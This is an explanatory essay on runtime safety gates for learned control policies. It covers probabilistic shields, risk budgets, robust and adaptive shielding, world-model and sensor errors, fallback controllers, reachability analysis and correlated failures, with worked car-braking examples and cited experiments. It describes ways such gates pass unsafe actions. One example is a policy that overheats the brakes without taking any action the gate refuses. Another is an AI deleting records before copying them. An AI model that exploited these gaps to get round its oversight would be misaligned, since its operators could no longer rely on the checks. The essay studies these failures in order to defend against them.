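Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated gate directly, but they can approach one by starting with a stricter gate and allowing more actions. Their offline construction starts with the classical shield and a log of what a policy proposed in past runs. For each logged proposal, it considers allowing that action whenever the same history occurs again, and calculates the probability of harm under the worst policy that the enlarged gate would allow. It keeps the addition if this probability is within the limit.

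At the fork, the log might first contain an accident on the left road. The gate adds it because the worst case is then 50%. It later rejects an accident on the right road because adding that too would bring the worst case to 100%. The result depends on the order of the log, so an early, useless risk can use up the allowance for a later, useful one.

The online construction needs no log. It starts with the classical shield and updates the gate after each run, using the actions that the policy proposed. The gate therefore refuses a risky action the first time, even if the action fits within the limit, and may allow it in later runs.

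Updating the gate during the run, so that it could allow such an action immediately, is unsafe. If the robot goes left and proposes the accident, the gate calculates that allowing it gives a worst case of 50%, and allows it. If the robot goes right, the gate starts from the same point and makes the same calculation, so it also allows the accident. Each updated gate is safe by itself, but each road uses up the whole allowance, so policy D causes an accident every time. The gate has to fix its rules for both roads before it detects which one the robot is on.

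### What the gates achieved in tests

Heck and colleagues tested the gates on four small simulated problems: a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that manages its battery, and two drone delivery tasks. The largest has about 87,000 states. A "greedy" policy ignored safety, a "timid" one had learned to prefer safe choices, and a third acted at random. In all four problems some policy could avoid harm completely, so r is zero at the start. The original δ-shield then blocks every risky action, since any multiple of zero is zero. They therefore included an additive version, which limits the amount added to the risk instead of the factor by which it grows.

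Each cell in the table shows the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the policy's actions that the gate left unchanged.

| Problem, policy and limit | Harm without a gate | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online construction | Offline construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 20% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 12.5%; 74% | 12.5%; 94% | 12.5%; 97% |
| Battery, greedy, 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 4.7%; 84% | 5.0%; 85% |
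| Smaller drone problem, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 16.0%; 54% | 20.0%; 66% |
| Larger drone problem, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 13.9%; 92% | 19.7%; 73% | 20.0%; 74% |
| Smaller drone problem, random, 5% | 96.2% | 0%; 72% | 5.2%; 84% | 0%; 72% | 0%; 72% |

In the corridor problem, the greedy policy was already within the limit, yet the classical shield changed 98% of its actions, while the offline construction changed 3%. The additive δ-shield allowed every action in the battery problem and exceeded the limit by a wide margin. In the larger drone problem, it stayed within the limit and interfered less than the gates with a guarantee, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

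The pessimistic gate did no better than the classical shield in these tests, apart from small differences due to simulation. The optimistic gate often broke the limit. With the random policy in the corridor, the robot fell into the pit in about 73% of runs under this gate, whether the limit was 5%, 10% or 20%.

The gains were smallest where the limit was strict. In eight of the nine combinations with a 1% limit, the share of the policy's actions left unchanged was less than five percentage points higher with the offline construction than with the classical shield. The exception was the timid policy in the smaller drone problem, where the share rose from 55% to 83%. Most applications in which an accident would be serious need limits far below 1%, so these results give little reason to expect large gains there.

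The random policy in the last row gained nothing, although the offline gate had a million recorded steps to learn from. This is probably because a random policy seldom repeats a history, and the gate allows risks only after histories it has already examined. A version that uses only the current state left 75% of the actions unchanged in that row, but it was usually more restrictive than the history-based gate in the corridor and with the greedy drones.

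The gates were fast enough for problems of this size. The slowest in the main comparison handled about 700 decisions per second, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The guarantee assumes that the gate has the complete Markov decision process with the correct probabilities. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the probabilities from data, which adds a source of error.

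### Letting the policy declare its risks

The impossibility theorem applies to gates that know nothing about the policy except what it does on the current run. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around it by having the policy supply the missing information. The policy starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. Whenever it chooses an action, it also declares how much of the budget it wants to have in each possible next state. The gate enforces two conditions:

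- The average of the declared budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No declared budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

At the fork, the policy has a budget of 50%. Policy B declares 100% for the left road and 0% for the right, which averages 50%, so the gate allows the accident on the left. Policy C declares the reverse. Policy D would have to declare 100% for both roads, which exceeds the budget, so the gate rejects the declaration. All three policies within the limit can now act unchanged.

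The gate works even if the policy can't be trusted, because it enforces what the policy declares. If B declares 0% for the right road and then proposes an accident there, the gate blocks it. In effect, the budget becomes part of the state, so the gate can again check the requirement step by step. The recoverable set now consists of the pairs of state and budget in which the budget is at least the lowest risk achievable from that state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that acts through this gate, and chooses based on the current state and budget, stays within the limit both during and after training.

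This needs a policy that produces budgets as well as actions, and existing policies produce only actions. It also needs the transition probabilities, at least for everything that affects safety.

### When the risk estimates are learned

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), a later method, doesn't need a model. It keeps the budget but replaces the calculated lowest risk with an estimate from a *critic*, a neural network that learns from experience how much harm will follow an action if the system then behaves as safely as possible. If the policy's proposal would exceed the budget, the gate substitutes the action with the lowest estimated harm, with just enough probability to bring the expected harm back within the budget. If the budget is already too small for any proposal, the gate always uses that action.

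ProSh limits an expected cost instead of a probability. The system incurs costs as it runs, for example 1 for each step above a speed limit, and later costs count for less because each step multiplies them by a discount factor γ. If the starting budget x₀ is large enough for the safest behaviour according to the critic, then

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. (The appendix has x₀/γ as the first term, which makes almost no difference when γ is close to 1.)

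The second term is slack that comes from the critic's errors, and it can be large. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so the slack is 400 times Δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 allows an extra cost of 4, compared with cost limits of 5 and 10 in the experiments.

The slack vanishes only as the critic's largest error goes to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list three cases in which theory predicts this. A critic that stores a separate value for each state and action converges if the system explores enough. Very large neural networks converge if training removes all error and leaves the network close to its initial parameters. Estimates from a fixed set of data can also converge as the set grows. None of these results shows how large Δ is at any given point in training, and operators can't measure the largest error over all states and actions without already knowing the correct values. The bound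 is probably weakest early in training, because the system has seen little, and that is also when protection matters most.

A limit on expected discounted cost is also weaker than a limit on the probability of harm. An expected cost of 10 could mean a cost of 10 on every run or a cost of 1,000 on one run in a hundred. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, an accident after 200 steps counts only about 37% as much as one at the start.

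ProSh was still safer than most of the alternatives in six simulated robot tasks. It stayed under the cost limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after a few steps on the two circling tasks. On the other two, where the robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, its average cost was under the limit but did not stay reliably below it across the three training runs. The only method that was safe on both of these tasks earned almost no reward.

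ProSh also allows less freedom than the earlier method, because a fixed rule divides the budget between the possible next states. At the fork, each road would get 50%, so the policy could cause an accident half the time on either road but couldn't follow B or C. The proof that the method preserves the best policy within the limit therefore covers only deterministic environments, where each action has a single outcome.

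### What an analysis of the policy could add

If a policy can't declare budgets, engineers could get the missing information by analysing it in advance. Suppose they prove that the policy always takes the safe action on the right road. The gate can then allow the accident on the left, because the total probability of harm is known to be 50%. Without that proof, a gate that allows the accident on the left must block any accident on the right, and so would interfere with policies such as C.

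The proof about the right road is a form of offline verification, though much smaller than a proof about the whole policy. As with other offline proofs, retraining the policy invalidates it. Knowledge of the policy therefore lets a gate that limits the probability of harm interfere less and still keep its guarantee. A later section considers other cases where such knowledge helps.

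## What happens when the world model or the state estimate is wrong?

The guarantees described so far hold for the world model and the state that the sensors report. If either is wrong, the gate can pass an unsafe action, called a *false accept*, even though its check works as proved. The cause may be wrong dynamics, a wrong estimate of the current state, or an effect that the model leaves out. These errors break different premises of the safety proof.

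### A wet road, a bad reading and a car behind

In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s could accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds if the obstacle was 36.4 m away. The gate assumed that the car could then brake at 6 m/s². Suppose the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². The car covers 2.015 m while accelerating and reaches 20.3 m/s, which leaves 34.385 m. The fallback controller then brakes fully, and the speed v at the obstacle is given by

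v² = 20.3² − 2 × 4 × 34.385 = 412.09 − 275.08 = 137.01.

The car hits the obstacle at about 11.7 m/s (42 km/h). If the gate had refused the acceleration and braked at once, the car would still have hit the obstacle at 10.4 m/s, because it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s on this road. The decisive false accepts came earlier, when the gate let the car get that close at that speed.

This error breaks the fifth premise, that the real next state is always one the model allows. After the first 0.1 seconds of braking, the model predicts a speed of 19.7 m/s, but the car is still going 19.9 m/s. The proof that the fallback controller keeps the car in the recoverable set is still valid for the modelled car, which has better grip on the road, but it doesn't apply to the real one.

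If the designers assume braking at 4 m/s² instead, the car needs 20.3²/8 = 51.51 m to stop after accelerating. It also covers 2.015 m while accelerating, so the gate must require about 53.5 m, whether the road is wet or dry.

A wrong state estimate breaks the sixth premise, that the gate receives the true current state or a set of states certain to contain it. Suppose the road is dry but the sensor reports 36.4 m when the obstacle is 34.4 m away. A correct reading that arrived 0.1 seconds late would cause the same error, since the car covers 2 m in that time. The next table compares this error with the wet road and with a speedometer that reads 1 m/s too low. In each row, the gate allows the acceleration and then brakes fully.

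| Error | Gate assumes | Reality | Speed at impact | Distance reading the gate should require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 6 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 11.7 m/s | 53.5 m |
| Distance | 36.4 m | 34.4 m | 4.8 m/s | 38.4 m |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 21 m/s | 6.5 m/s | 39.9 m |

If the designers know how large the sensor errors can be, the gate can check the action from every state consistent with the readings. Allowing for both sensor errors at once raises the required distance reading to about 41.9 m. A fallback controller that brakes fully needs no reading, but one that steers around the obstacle would also rely on the faulty sensor and may need the same protection.

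Omitted effects are harder to allow for. Suppose the model leaves out a car that is following closely. The gate brakes hard, the front car stops short of the obstacle as predicted, and the car behind hits the front car. Every prediction was correct, but the specification couldn't rule out this collision because it can refer only to things in the model. This breaks the second premise, that the specification captures what people want to avoid. If the impact also pushes the front car into the obstacle, the fifth premise fails too.

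An omission can also break the seventh premise, that the policy can affect the world only through the gate. The designers might let the policy control the indicators without a check, since indicators don't move the car, but a false signal could make another driver pull out.

Dalrymple and colleagues rule out such omissions by definition, because they require the world model in a guaranteed safe system to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. That is the right requirement, but engineers can't confirm by examining the model that they have met it, because the effects they forgot don't appear in it.

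### How wide should the model be?

To allow for wet roads, engineers can use a model in which full braking decelerates the car at anywhere from 4 to 6 m/s². Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls this kind of model a *sound overapproximation*. It doesn't need to predict exactly what will happen, as long as what happens is among the outcomes it allows. For example, a model that only restricts a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature.

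A model that allows anything to happen is always sound, but it is useless because no state is recoverable under it. Even a modest widening can make a model much more restrictive. If the designers also allow for ice, on which the car might brake at only 1 m/s², the required distance rises from 53.5 m to about 208 m. The practical question is whether a model can cover everything that might really happen and still permit useful actions.

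Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, because an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex for anyone to interpret. The model would instead allow a set of behaviours, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. A larger set makes the gate more cautious. If the set includes any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the gate would make a car creep past every pedestrian.

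Another option is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong and reduce the guarantee accordingly. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is safe on the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The car's gate makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 96.5% for one hour of driving but only 2.7% for a hundred hours. These are lower bounds, and many model errors do no harm. But someone has to justify the value of ε, and it must hold wherever the policy takes the system, including states the policy reaches because the model is wrong about them (discussed in a later section).

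### Learning the margin from data

When the uncertainty is about probabilities, engineers can estimate it from samples. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget method from the previous section to a world model whose transition probabilities are each known only to within a range. The gate now averages the policy's declared budgets using the worst probabilities in those ranges.

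Suppose the designers know only that the probability of going left at the previous section's fork is between 45% and 55%. Policy B, which always has an accident on the left road and never on the right, could then have one in 55% of runs, above the 50% limit. The gate therefore rejects its budgets. The gate would accept a budget of 90% for the left road and zero for the right, since 55% of 90% is 49.5%.

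Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the ranges by sampling every action in every state many times in a simulator. They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, for each transition probability. They make the intervals wide enough that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true values at once.

In a large model with 10,000 possible transitions, each interval may have at most a 0.05/10,000 probability of being wrong. If an action causes no accidents in 100 samples, the upper limit on its accident probability is still about 12%. After 20,000 samples without an accident, the limit falls to about 0.06%. A gate that used the observed frequency would set the probability to zero in both cases.

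Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy acting through the robust gate meets the limit on harm if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. Under further assumptions, the gate also restricts the policy only slightly more than the intervals require. They tested the gate on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. They required a 95% probability of staying safe in ordinary Pacman but only 50% in a slippery version, where Pacman sometimes moves in the wrong direction.

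With small or moderate samples, gates built from observed frequencies often missed the safety requirement, although the policies they checked often earned high rewards. The robust gates met it in all the problems, though at first they were much more cautious than necessary. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left such wide intervals that no gate could meet the requirement. With more samples, rewards approached those of a gate that knew the true probabilities. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, which is a rough check on a requirement as strict as the 99% in one of the grid problems, so the proof is better evidence of safety there than the measurements.

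The 95% confidence applies to the model, not to individual runs. In ordinary Pacman, where the limit on harm is 5%, the probability of harm on a run could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75% once the 5% chance that the intervals are wrong is included. More runs don't average this out, because a wrong interval stays wrong on every run.

The method also relies on the simulator being accurate. If engineers sample braking in a simulator of dry roads but the real roads are wet, more samples only make them more confident in the wrong value. The intervals account for sampling error but not for differences between the simulator and the world.

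Sampling alone cannot prove that an unseen transition is impossible. The designers must know in advance either which transitions can happen or the smallest probability a possible transition can have. They also need a finite description of everything relevant to safety, and the gate must identify the current state correctly. For Pacman, this description has 4,624 states and leaves out the coins, which affect the score but not whether the ghost catches him. Robust shielding therefore handles one kind of error in the dynamics, but it assumes that the state estimate is correct and that the description leaves out nothing important.

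### Updating the model while the policy learns

Using data from the real environment avoids the simulator problem, but collecting it means taking risks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a gate that learns transition probabilities while the policy trains. The designers supply the list of possible transitions in advance. By default, the system re-estimates their probabilities and rebuilds the gate every 1,000 episodes.

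This gate allows an action if the system could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it allows any action within one percentage point of the safest. Like the δ-shield, it doesn't account for risks already taken, so it can't guarantee a limit on the total risk over the whole run.

The gate also needs a rule for actions whose risk is known only as a range. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust gate blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. If the true risk is 10%, the robust gate can prevent the system from ever learning this, because the system never tries the action. The researchers therefore let the policy bypass the gate and act at random on 5% of steps. This helped it find better routes in some problems, but it breaks the premise that the gate checks every action.

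They ran each configuration 100 times on five small simulated problems and calculated the risk of each final policy from the true probabilities. In one problem, the system must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a gate, the final policy failed in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive gate, it failed in about 4%, roughly the same as with a gate that knew the true probabilities. Its average reward, however, was less than half as high as with that gate (8.3 against 19.9).

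More data didn't always make the gate safer. Rebuilding it every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced the risk from 8.2% to zero in the gravity problem, but raised it from 7.0% to 12.9% in an aircraft problem. The researchers explain that the policy collects the most data on the first route it finds, which narrows that route's risk range and can make it look safer to a robust gate than routes with little data. The gate may then keep the aircraft on that route even if a safer one exists.

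The results also depended on how many steps ahead the gate checked. In a problem with a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long, gates that checked 75 or fewer steps ahead let the policy take the dangerous road, which ended in failure 40.1% of the time. A gate that checked 100 steps ahead reduced this to zero. More accurate probabilities wouldn't have helped the gates with shorter ranges, because the harm came after the last step they checked.

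Only one of the three estimation methods has a guarantee for a finite amount of data. The researchers set it to 90% confidence, and its estimates sometimes remained too imprecise to identify any action that met the 95% requirement. Their default method eventually converges to the true probabilities but gives no bound on its error in the meantime. All three methods assume a fixed environment, so a road that becomes wet after the car has learned to drive on it would violate that assumption.

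### Can anyone model an open-ended world?

These methods start from a list of states and possible transitions, and critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write one for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, which only approximate the physical world. In the paper's example, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the onboard software of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars, but nobody proved that it would land. One analysis cited in the paper attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

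His main example of excessive complexity is a machine that synthesises DNA. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about the body's initial state. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain.

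Ammann replies that a safety proof doesn't need a precise prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it might be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body or knowing the body's complete initial state. More generally, she argues that a model that allows for a range of starting values needs only that range as initial data.

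This addresses the demand for precision better than the problem of omissions. Ammann's check covers one route to harm, a virus entering a cell. It would miss another that Dickson mentions, inserting a sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, proposes a narrower solution in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a gate would stop the machine from making anything else. That is much easier to verify, but the board has to make the hard judgement about biology, and the machine can't make anything new without its approval.

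Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software developer who works on testing tools, objects to moving the problem in this way. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that advocates still have to show that their world model matches reality, and that he would rather they studied the threats directly. In a reply to Ammann, he calls it "risible" to claim that sound models with useful content are feasible, and asks for a demonstration. He also complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed settings when arguing that the work is feasible, but near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important.

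Ammann and Dalrymple et al. both answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing also rests on such assumptions, since a million miles of safe driving is evidence about the next million only if conditions stay the same. Those conditions could change, because human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

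This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks testing avoids assumptions, but it doesn't show that a particular model is good enough. A test on a real road includes the car behind even if the model's designers left it out, so testing can reveal omissions that no proof on the model would find.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a planner only needs good predictions along the route it chooses and can correct them as it goes, while a gate needs a model that is sound for every action it might pass and that people have some reason to trust.

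The two sides disagree more about how important the method is than about where to use it. Ammann thinks it best suits areas with solid science and little chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open to specify safety formally. She expects many narrow applications to add up to a broad benefit. On the available evidence, the critics are right about conversation and other open-ended settings, but the braking car shows that a sound model can be useful where engineers can bound the relevant quantities.

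### Does an offline proof avoid the problem?

Doubts about the world model apply equally to offline verification, since a policy proved safe on the assumption that the car brakes at 6 m/s² can still crash on a wet road. Hatfield-Dodds also raises the difficulty of verifying large networks, and Ammann largely agrees, but this difficulty affects only proofs about the policy.

But a gate and an offline proof need different models, and the gate's model can be simpler in one respect. If a policy drives from camera images, a proof about its driving needs a model of which images can appear in each situation. The gate needs only a model of how the car moves, along with distance and speed, which it can take from separate sensors.

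The gate can also use information that isn't available before deployment. With a reliable measurement of the road's grip, it could require 36.4 m in dry weather and 53.5 m in the rain. An offline proof must cover both conditions, though the policy it verifies can also adapt to them. But the gate then relies on another sensor, so a wrong grip estimate becomes as dangerous as wrong dynamics.

Because the gate's guarantee covers every policy, its model must be right for any action the gate might pass, including manoeuvres that no sensible driver would attempt. A proof about one policy requires the model to be right only in the situations that policy can reach. Designers can narrow the range over which the gate's model must be right by making the gate refuse actions in conditions where they haven't validated the model.

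Ammann suggests that Black-box Simplex eases the problem because the gate has to verify the policy's actions only a couple of steps ahead. This does not help on the wet road, where the model was right about the 0.1 seconds in which the policy controlled the car and its error was in the 34 m of braking that followed. The gate has to predict that recovery however briefly the policy acts.

A policy's caution can also hide a model error. A policy that always stays 60 m from obstacles at 20 m/s would be safe on the wet road even with the faulty gate. But the gate's guarantee doesn't require such caution, so a policy could drive at the edge of the recoverable set, where a small model error is enough to cause a crash.

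## How reliable must the fallback controller be?

A gate can safely refuse an action only if the fallback controller has a safe one to replace it. The more often the gate hands over control, the more reliable that controller must be. Suppose people will accept one accident per million hours of driving. If the gate hands over control once an hour, at most one handover in a million can end in an accident. If it hands over once every thousand hours, one handover in a thousand can.

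Designers can't count on a lower rate of rescues if nobody has verified the policy. Tests measure how often a policy has needed rescuing so far, but retraining it or moving it to a busier city can change that rate. A gate that is supposed to work with any policy therefore needs a fallback controller that works practically every time.

### Four ways to fail behind a correct gate

The fallback controller must be safe from every state in which the gate may hand over control. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), as in Simplex generally, its certificate covers only handovers inside the recoverable set. If engineers got that set wrong, the gate can check the state against it correctly and still hand over too late. For example, if they calculated the set for straight roads, full braking can send the car off the road in a bend, where the tyres have to turn the car as well as slow it. A robot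 in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) met sharper turns than the offline analysis had covered. It stayed safe, but the proof did not guarantee that it would.

The fallback controller must also act within the time the gate allows for. In the earlier example, the gate let a car accelerate when the obstacle was 36.4 m away, on the assumption that full braking would begin 0.1 seconds later. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the car covers a further 6.1 m at 20.3 m/s. It then needs 34.3 m to stop but has only 28.3 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h).

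Even a timely command is useless if the equipment that carries it out has failed, and the policy may have caused the failure. A policy that rides the brakes all the way down a mountain can overheat them without taking any action that the gate would refuse. To prevent this, engineers have to include brake temperature in the state and treat a car with hot brakes as harder to stop.

Phan and colleagues consider a similar problem with a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery runs low, the fallback controller for mission planning sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. The gate can calculate when to switch because the return trip takes no more energy than the rover has used since leaving the station. But that is true only if the navigation system also switches to its own fallback controller, since the usual one might take a longer route. If only mission planning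 switched, the rover could run out of power on the way back even if the switch happened on time.

The system must stay safe for as long as the fallback controller is in charge. If a car stops in a motorway lane to avoid an obstacle, another car may hit it a minute later. The learned policy cannot always take over again quickly. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the fallback controller had to keep control for 12.45 seconds each time, so its safety proof had to cover at least that long.

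### How engineers compute the recoverable set

One way to prove that a set is recoverable is to find a *barrier certificate*. This is a function h of the state that is negative in every unacceptable state and that the fallback controller never lets fall from zero or above to below zero. If h starts at zero or above, the system can then never reach an unacceptable state. For the braking car, at distance d from the obstacle and speed v, a suitable function is

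h = d − v²/12.

Full braking at 6 m/s² reduces d and the stopping distance v²/12 at the same rate, so h stays constant and the proof is complete.

This proof fails if the fallback controller brakes at only 3 m/s². The stopping distance in the formula then shrinks only half as fast as the real distance, so h falls and can become negative. The function d − v²/6 works instead, but it requires 66.7 m at 20 m/s rather than 33.3 m. The gate would therefore have to take over from the policy in many states where it could have waited with the stronger controller.

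The other common method is *reachability analysis*. Engineers calculate which states the system could pass through under the fallback controller, given a set of starting states. If all of those states are acceptable, and the system ends up in a region already proved safe, they can add the starting states to the recoverable set. The exact set of reachable states usually has a complicated shape, so software encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The box includes some states that the system can't reach, and this excess tends to grow with each step of the calculation. The method is therefore conservative and may reject states from which the system could have recovered.

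In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Their fallback controller steers towards a point a short way ahead. They first proved that the robot settles back onto the path from a small range of positions and headings. They then divided all positions and headings into cells and kept each cell from which the robot would always stay within a metre of the path and reach that small range within 3.5 seconds. They split any cell that failed and tested the pieces.

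They did this separately for different curvatures of the path, because the robot can recover from some states on a gentle bend but not on a tight one. The gate then checks only the results for the bends just ahead, so more states count as recoverable than if the robot had to be able to recover from them on every bend. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback controller, but looking up the results on the robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

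Several fallback controllers can cover more states than one, since only one of them has to work in any given state. Jäger and colleagues combined a slow controller, which could recover from more states, with a faster version that usually finished sooner. In 1,000 simulated runs of each arrangement, they reversed the policy's steering for three seconds. With both versions available, the robot drifted an average of 0.44 m from the path before the gate intervened, compared with 0.41 m for the slow version alone and 0.39 m for the fast one. It always stayed within a metre of the path.

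These simulations used the same equations as the proof. The same kind of gate let the real robot stray by as much as 11.4 m. Jäger and colleagues had left effects such as wheel slip and motor delay out of their model, and their gate looked only 0.05 seconds ahead. Looking half a second ahead kept the robot within a metre when it had either fallback controller alone. With both, it still broke the limit in three of 43 interventions, when the gate switched to the fast version during a recovery. Adding the second controller had enlarged the recoverable set in the model, but it also introduced a manoeuvre for which the model was inaccurate. Looking 0.75 seconds ahead kept every deviation below 0.7 m, though the researchers found that margin by trial and did not prove it was sufficient.

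### Enlarging the set by computing online

Simulating every state in advance is infeasible for most systems. The slides for *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) give the example of a system with 11 variables and 100 values of each. At a microsecond per simulation, covering every combination would take 317 million years and still leave gaps between the simulated states.

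An older method avoids this by finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable set. The ellipsoid is easy to check but leaves out many recoverable states. It excludes those in which the motor would reach its maximum force, and its rounded shape misses the corners. A ball fills 31% of the smallest box around it in four dimensions, but only about 0.25% in ten. To allow for the policy's actions between checks, engineers commonly shrink the set again by the maximum distance the state could move in one time step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains.

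*Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) keeps the ellipsoid but lets the system leave it temporarily. The gate predicts where the proposed command leads, then calculates a box around all the states the system could pass through if the fallback controller took over there. It allows the command if the box stays within the safety limits and ends inside the ellipsoid. While time remains, the gate repeats the calculation with steps half as long, which gives a tighter box.

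The method was tested on an inverted pendulum, which a controller must keep upright using a motor of limited force. The usable set of states was 227% larger than with the older method. According to the slides, simulation put the greatest possible gain at 247%, so the set covered more than nine-tenths of the states from which recovery was possible. The journal version, *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016), describes the set only as "over twice as large", but reports that the calculation also ran on small embedded processors.

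Many safety-critical systems need calculations that finish within a guaranteed time, but a calculation that keeps improving its answer until it is stopped has no fixed finishing time. Lübke and Schupp (2021), in *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design*, set the precision in advance to fit the time available. The shortest time they could guarantee on one microprocessor was about 33 milliseconds, which is less than the 100 milliseconds between decisions in the car example. Black-box Simplex does even more of the work at run time by checking the fallback controller's whole plan.

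### When the policy and the fallback fail together

Two safeguards can be far more reliable than one if their failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note that, in that case, two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². The failures of a policy and its fallback controller are seldom independent. They may use the same sensors, battery and computer, or depend on the same wrong model.

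Suppose the policy gets into danger on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback controller would fail on one trip in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in a million trips. Now suppose that one trip in 10,000 has a power failure that disables both, and that their remaining failures are independent. The probability of an accident is then about

0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00010081,

or roughly one in 10,000 trips. That is 100 times the first estimate, although each controller still fails exactly as often as before. Testing them separately would not reveal the difference. Removing every independent failure would barely help either, because the power failures would remain.

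Giving each controller its own battery solves that problem, but difficult conditions can still make both controllers fail together, even if they share no parts. Suppose one trip in 100 is foggy, and each controller fails on 10% of foggy trips and never otherwise. Each fails on one trip in 1,000 overall, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all trips, even if their failures in fog are independent. The fallback controller's failure rate matters on trips where the policy has already failed, and on those trips it is 10%, compared with 0.1% across all trips.

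The policy and the fallback controller can be even more likely to fail together if engineers design both with the same wrong model. If they train the policy in a simulator that has only dry roads and use the same simulator to design the fallback controller, the policy drives too fast in the rain and the fallback controller brakes too late. Running the two on separate computers would not help, because both designs would still contain the same mistake.

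The best protection is a fallback controller that depends on fewer things than the main controller. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose backup system has a smaller safety specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The backup might only have to avoid collisions, not reach the destination or obey every traffic rule. Separate sensors and power supplies also help, though they require extra equipment, and both controllers still depend on the same tyres and road.

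### Where stopping is not safe

A moving car can't simply be switched off, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, but it is usually only seconds away from a state in which it can safely do nothing. An aircraft may be hours away from one. Its fallback controller has to keep flying, with working engines and sensors, until the aircraft lands. Circling is safe only while there is enough fuel left to reach a runway, so the recoverable set shrinks as the aircraft burns fuel. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, can use a predefined roll and pull-up because a pilot takes over again afterwards.

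Power grids have to match supply to demand at every moment. If a gate responds to a faulty controller by disconnecting its generator, the other generators have to make up the shortfall and may overload too. The fallback controller must therefore keep regulating the grid. Barrier-based Simplex, a gate with a switching rule derived from a barrier certificate, uses such a fallback for a microgrid, a small local network. In a detailed simulation, it kept the microgrid safe even when attackers interfered with the neural network controlling it. A national grid would be harder, because a proof would have to cover the responses of many other operators and machines.

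Software can also be unsafe to stop, even though nothing is moving. For example, an AI system transferring records between databases might delete the originals before copying them. If a gate then blocks the copying, the records are lost. An interrupted update can similarly leave a device unable to start. Before allowing the first irreversible step, the gate therefore has to check that the fallback controller can finish the job or undo it. Checking each command separately is not enough to establish this.

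A fallback controller that has to keep acting is much harder to verify than one that only applies the brakes. The controller may still be simpler than the policy, because it can ignore comfort, fuel economy and most of the mission. But if it has to fly an aircraft through bad weather and land it, engineers may have to produce the kind of proof for the fallback controller that they avoided for the policy.

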